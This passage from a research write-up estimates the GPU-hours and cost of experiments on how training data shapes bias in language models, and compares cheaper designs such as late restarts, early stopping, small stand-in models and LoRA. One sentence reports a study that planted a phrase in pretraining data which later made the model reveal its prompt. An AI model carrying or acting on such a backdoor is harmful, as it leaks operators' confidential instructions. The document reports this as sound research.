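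An estimate based on energy use is higher still. Walsh and colleagues report that the GPUs used 131 megawatt-hours to pretrain OLMo 2 7B, but they do not give the hours. Records for Olmo 3 7B in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* by Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) imply an average of 0.61 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, OLMo 2 7B would have taken about 214,000 GPU-hours.

| Basis of the estimate | H100-hours per run | Twelve runs | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
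|---|---|---|---|
| The rule, at 40% of peak speed | 118,000 | 1.4 million | $3.9 million |
| Measured speed of Olmo 3 7B | 144,000 | 1.7 million | $4.7 million |
| Energy use of OLMo 2 7B | 214,000 | 2.6 million | $7.0 million |

None of these figures includes pilot runs or failures. Biderman and colleagues had to train both versions of the Pythia suite a second time, which doubled the total to 544,280 hours on A100s, an older Nvidia GPU. *LinMix* (2026), a study of data mixtures, says its reported experiments took about 34,000 GPU-hours and estimates that the whole project used 51,000.

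Training the models into finished assistants would add little to the cost. Morrison and colleagues report that the final SFT, DPO and RLVR runs of Olmo 3 7B Instruct took 4,169 GPU-hours, compared with 246,513 for everything before them. At that rate, the final runs for all twelve models would take about 50,000 GPU-hours and cost $137,000.

Smaller models and shorter runs cost much less. By the rule, twelve runs of a model with 1 billion weights, each on 4 trillion tokens, cost about $550,000. OLMo 2 1B actually has about 1.5 billion weights, so twelve runs of it would cost closer to $830,000. If each run of a model with 1 billion weights used 100 billion tokens, as in the DataDecide models, twelve runs would cost only $14,000 by the rule. In practice they might cost $24,000, since a 1B model in *LinMix* took 233 hours to train on 32 billion tokens on a close relative of the H100.

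### Who could afford it?

A developer of large models could do all twelve runs. AI2 used 1,024 H100s for about 56 days on Olmo 3 32B, or 1.4 million GPU-hours, which is as much as the twelve runs need by the rule. Morrison and colleagues found that the whole Olmo 3 project took 8.34 million GPU-hours, 82% of them for development, meaning experiments, failed runs and comparisons of settings. Twelve runs would have added about a sixth to that total.

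Public supercomputers have also supplied computing on this scale. The Swiss national supercomputing centre provided about 6 million GPU-hours for the largest *Apertus* model, more than four times the rule's estimate for the twelve runs. AI2 used 4.9 million hours on Frontier, a United States government machine, to generate training data for Olmo 3, although Frontier uses a different type of GPU.

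A university group with its own hardware could run a smaller version. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) estimates that a machine with four H100s, then priced at about $130,000, can train Pythia 1B in eight or nine days. Twelve runs would take a little over three months. The paper spreads the hardware's price over five years, which gives $600 per run, or $7,200 for twelve.

The GPU-hours needed at this size depend heavily on the software and hardware set-up. The same paper's figures imply about 1,600 GPU-hours for Pythia 1B on A100s, but Biderman and colleagues needed 4,830, and *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports 5,700 for a similar model. Consumer graphics cards are a cheaper option. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes training a model on them in about 22,500 GPU-hours for less than $5,090, so twelve such runs would cost about $61,000.

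Most published research on bias has had to work within tighter limits:

- Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights so that they could afford more seeds and checkpoints. By Biderman and colleagues' figures, nine new runs of Pythia 410M take about 23,000 A100-hours. Nine runs of Pythia 6.9B would have taken 301,500, more than twice as much as one copy of the entire Pythia suite.
- Yahia and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion weights because they had too few GPUs, although they were only testing checkpoints and did not train any models.
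- Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different corpora, which would have been the most direct test of their hypothesis. They called it "costly and unrealistic" and relied on fine-tuning.

### What money cannot replace

Some experiments are impossible at any price because the developer has not released what they require. The obstacle depends on what is missing:

| Not released | What a well-funded researcher can still do |
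|---|---|
| Order of the data | Put the public text in a new order and use that order in both arms, without reproducing the original run |
| Optimizer state | Restart both arms with a fresh optimizer and compare them only with each other |
| Early checkpoints | Train again from the beginning, if the text, code and seed are public |
| Training text | Run experiments on other models, and infer what probably happened in this one |
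| Weights | Send prompts and read the replies |

Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that trained ten models with 7 billion weights, each on 210 billion tokens and with its own seed. The team analysed 21 checkpoints of each run but had not released them. Researchers could use them to measure how much bias scores vary between seeds at this size, which is now a guess based on Pythia 410M. By the rule, training all ten again would take about 62,000 H100-hours and cost about $170,000.

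A company with a closed model has access to everything in the table, and it has often already paid to train models that it could usefully compare. Experiments accounted for 97.5% of the computing used for mid-training and data mixing in the development of Olmo 3. A developer that trains many variants to choose a data recipe could run a bias test on each one for little more than the cost of the test. Outsiders would learn from this only if the developer published the scores and described each recipe.

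### Restarting late or stopping early

Repeating the last 7% of a run costs about 7% as much as the full run. For the 7-billion-weight model, that is 8,300 GPU-hours or $23,000, so six repeats with each of the two versions of the text would cost about $270,000. But all twelve would start from the same checkpoint, so they would share their initial weights and the first 93% of the text. Repeats with the same version could differ only in the order of the late text and in small hardware irregularities.

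To average over seeds properly, a researcher needs several independently trained models. They could train six models to the end on the original text, save a checkpoint of each at 93% of training, and repeat the last 7% of each run with the changed text. This takes 6 × 1.07 = 6.42 runs' worth of computing, which is just under 50% less than the 12 runs in the full experiment.

Using existing models takes much less compute. PolyPythias provides ten seeds of Pythia 410M, and van der Wal and colleagues have published the shuffled text for each. Repeating the last 7% of one run takes about 180 A100-hours, so repeating it for all ten seeds, with and without swapped pronouns, would take about 3,600. A machine with eight A100s could finish in under three weeks. This experiment would show how much the effect of Biderman and colleagues' pronoun swap depends on the seed.

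A late restart cannot show how a bias first arises, so a researcher studying that question can instead train from the beginning and stop early. The overall stereotype score rises mostly near the start of pretraining, so the rest of the run may not be needed. Training the 7-billion-weight model on its first 100 billion tokens takes 2.5% of the full run, and twelve such runs cost about $97,000.

Stopping after 10 billion tokens would cut the cost of twelve runs to about $10,000, but that is probably too soon for a model of this size. Developers raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, and for Olmo 3 7B this took 2,000 steps, or about 8 billion tokens. A comparison at 10 billion tokens would mostly cover this unusual period.

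If the runs are stopped early, a difference between the arms might not last, but a researcher could check by continuing one pair of runs for longer. Research on memorization offers some evidence that unfinished runs are informative. Biderman and colleagues cite a finding that a model's own intermediate checkpoints are better predictors of what it will finally memorize than smaller, fully trained models are.

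### Ten experiments in one run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Sebastian Bordt and Martin Pawelczyk reduce the cost differently, by putting several experiments into one training run. They trained their version of OLMo 2 1B on 210 billion tokens and made ten separate changes to the text, affecting 3.7 billion tokens (1.8%) in total. One experiment added facts about invented people and places, another added answers to benchmark questions, and a third planted a phrase that later made the model reveal its prompt.

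Bordt and Pawelczyk compared the altered model with AI2's original. Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies and reached the same broad conclusions. On 10,000 benchmark questions not used in the experiments, the altered model scored 55.15% and the original 55.51%, so the changes had hardly affected its general ability. The researchers also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion weights.

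The method works only if the experiments are independent, meaning that the result of each has the same distribution whether it is the only change in the run or is combined with any of the others. Ten experiments can be combined in 1,024 ways, which is far too many to train.

Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore test for interference with short runs before the main one. They start from an intermediate checkpoint, replace about 1% of the text with the material for one experiment, train for a few steps and measure the results of all the experiments. They repeat this for each experiment, and once more with all of them together. Here is how the test might look for three bias experiments, with invented changes in percentage points:

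| Text that changes | Score for gender and jobs | Score for age | Score for nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns near jobs | −6.0 | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| Sentences about old people | −0.2 | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| Sentences about nationalities | +0.1 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| All three | −6.1 | −5.4 | −3.0 |

The nationality experiment is independent of the other two here, but the pronoun experiment affects the age results. Changing the pronouns also lowers the age score by 1.5 points, perhaps because many of the age items contain "he" or "she". A researcher who made all three changes in one run would attribute a fall of 5.4 points to the sentences about old people, which cause a fall of only 4.0.

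Bordt and Pawelczyk found no sign of interference among their experiments. To check that their test could detect interference, they applied it to benchmarks that cover similar material. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

Bias experiments are more likely to interfere with each other than the ten in Bordt and Pawelczyk's study. An invented person's name occurs only in the text added for that experiment, whereas pronouns occur throughout the training data. The main problem is how widely the changes are spread, rather than how much text they affect. Nadkarni and colleagues' pronoun swap changed less than 1% of the tokens, but these were spread over many documents. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour or when one changes a large part of the data. By that standard,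 two experiments on gender should not share a run, and a change of data recipe should have a run to itself. Experiments on gender and nationality might be able to share a run, but a researcher would have to test this first.

Finding no interference in the short test is encouraging but doesn't rule it out. The test covers only a brief stretch of training from one checkpoint, so it would miss interference that appears later. It can also miss small effects. If each entry in the table had a margin of error of 2 points, the 1.5-point effect of pronouns on the age score would look like noise.

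Experiments that share a run still need several seeds, because a single run gives each experiment only one result. A researcher could do both with twelve runs, including each change in six runs and leaving it out of the other six, with a different combination of changes in every run. Each question would then have six runs in each arm, as in the full experiment, and ten questions would share the $3.9 million cost. The changes would still have to be small and nearly independent.

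### Small models as stand-ins

Small models take so little compute that a researcher can train hundreds of them. *LinMix* used 1,024 models with 100 million weights each, all trained on different mixtures of sources, and training them took about 1,800 GPU-hours in total. Training a single model with 4 billion weights took 1,700. A researcher could use that many small models to estimate how dozens of sources affect a bias score, though the estimates would apply to larger models only if those respond in the same way.

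The evidence on that condition is mixed. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of all five PolyPythias sizes passed through similar phases at similar steps. But accuracy fell between about steps 10,000 and 100,000 in all but the largest size, which has 410 million weights. The researchers connect this to the known tendency of very small models to get worse late in training. Such models may be reasonable substitutes for larger ones in studying the early rise in bias, but poor ones in studying anything that happens later.

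Changes to the data also tend to have larger effects in larger models. Bordt and Pawelczyk found this in most of their experiments, and some effects appeared only in models above a certain size. Models with at least 546 million weights learned to solve the added mathematics problems, while the one with 179 million did not. In the pronoun experiments, the swap had a greater effect on larger Pythia models but a smaller one on the larger OLMo 2 model. A small model may therefore show the direction of an effect more reliably than its magnitude.

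Ettinger and colleagues found that small models often do no better than chance on multiple-choice questions, so they compared data recipes by the probability the models gave to the correct answer. For the same reason, sentence pairs are probably a better test than BBQ, which is multiple-choice, when a small model is used in place of a large one.

DataDecide has 14 model sizes per recipe, so it could be used to test directly whether bias in small models predicts bias in larger ones. Yahia and colleagues measured bias only in the largest size. If someone tested the smaller ones too, the simplest measure of success would be how often, for a pair of recipes, the one with the higher stereotype score in a small model also has the higher score in a large one. The 25 recipes give 300 pairs to compare.

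Guessing would give 50% agreement, but the best realistic figure is well below 100%, because the large models' scores are noisy themselves. By the earlier estimate, differences between seeds account for about 47% of the variance in the recipes' CrowS-Pairs scores. Two sets of 1B models with different seeds should therefore correlate at about *r* = 0.53. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the two sets will put a pair of recipes in the same order with probability

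½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

which is 68% for *r* = 0.53. A small model that agreed with the large one 65% of the time would be almost as informative as a second large run. Averaging three seeds per recipe would raise *r* to about 0.77 and the expected agreement to 78%.

### LoRA in place of full fine-tuning

Fine-tuning experiments are cheap compared with pretraining, but they can still be too demanding for a small research group, mainly because they need so much memory. In a common set-up, a model with 7 billion weights needs 14 gigabytes for the weights, another 14 for their gradients, and 56 for the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. The total is 84 gigabytes, more than the 80 on a standard H100, before counting the model's activations.

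LoRA avoids most of this because only its small set of additional weights needs gradients and running averages. It saves less time than memory because the model still has to process every token with all its weights and pass the error back through every layer. LoRA removes only two of the six operations per weight and token, those that calculate the gradients of the original weights, so it reduces the arithmetic by at most about a third.

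LoRA results may also differ from those of full fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues' LoRA models reproduced the original assistants' biases only moderately well, though chance and a smaller dataset probably explain part of the difference. In more than two thirds of cases, their models either kept the direction of the original bias or differed from it by no more than chance would explain.

This makes LoRA useful for screening. A researcher could use it to compare many combinations of base model and dataset, then fully fine-tune the few that matter most for the conclusion. If LoRA and full fine-tuning give different results for those few, the rest of the screening results are doubtful.

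### The designs compared

The table shows the cost of each design as a share of the full experiment's cost. Unless a row lists a different size, the model has 7 billion weights and trains on 4 trillion tokens.

| Design | Question it answers | Relative cost | Assumption it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve full runs, six with each version of the text | How much does the change alter bias, on average over seeds? | 100% | Both versions of the model can be tested fairly |
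| Six full runs, with the last 7% of each repeated on changed text | How much does a late change alter bias, on average over seeds? | 54% | A late change is the one of interest |
| One full run with ten small changes | What does each change do in this run? | 8% for all ten | The changes do not interfere, and an unchanged run is available for comparison |
| Last 7% of one released run, repeated twelve times | What does a late change do to this model? | 7% | The released run is typical, if the result is to apply to other models |
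| Two base models, two fine-tuning datasets and three seeds, with all weights trained | Does bias vary more with the base model or with the fine-tuning data? | 3.5% | The chosen models and datasets are typical |
| The same with LoRA | The same | Less than 3.5% | LoRA changes bias as full fine-tuning would |
| First 100 billion tokens, twelve runs | Does the change affect how bias first arises? | 2.5% | The early difference lasts, if the result is to apply to finished models |
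| Model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, twelve runs | Does the change alter bias in a small model? | 0.4% | Larger models respond in the same direction |
| Tests on existing checkpoints | When did the score change? | No training | The test measures the same thing at every checkpoint |
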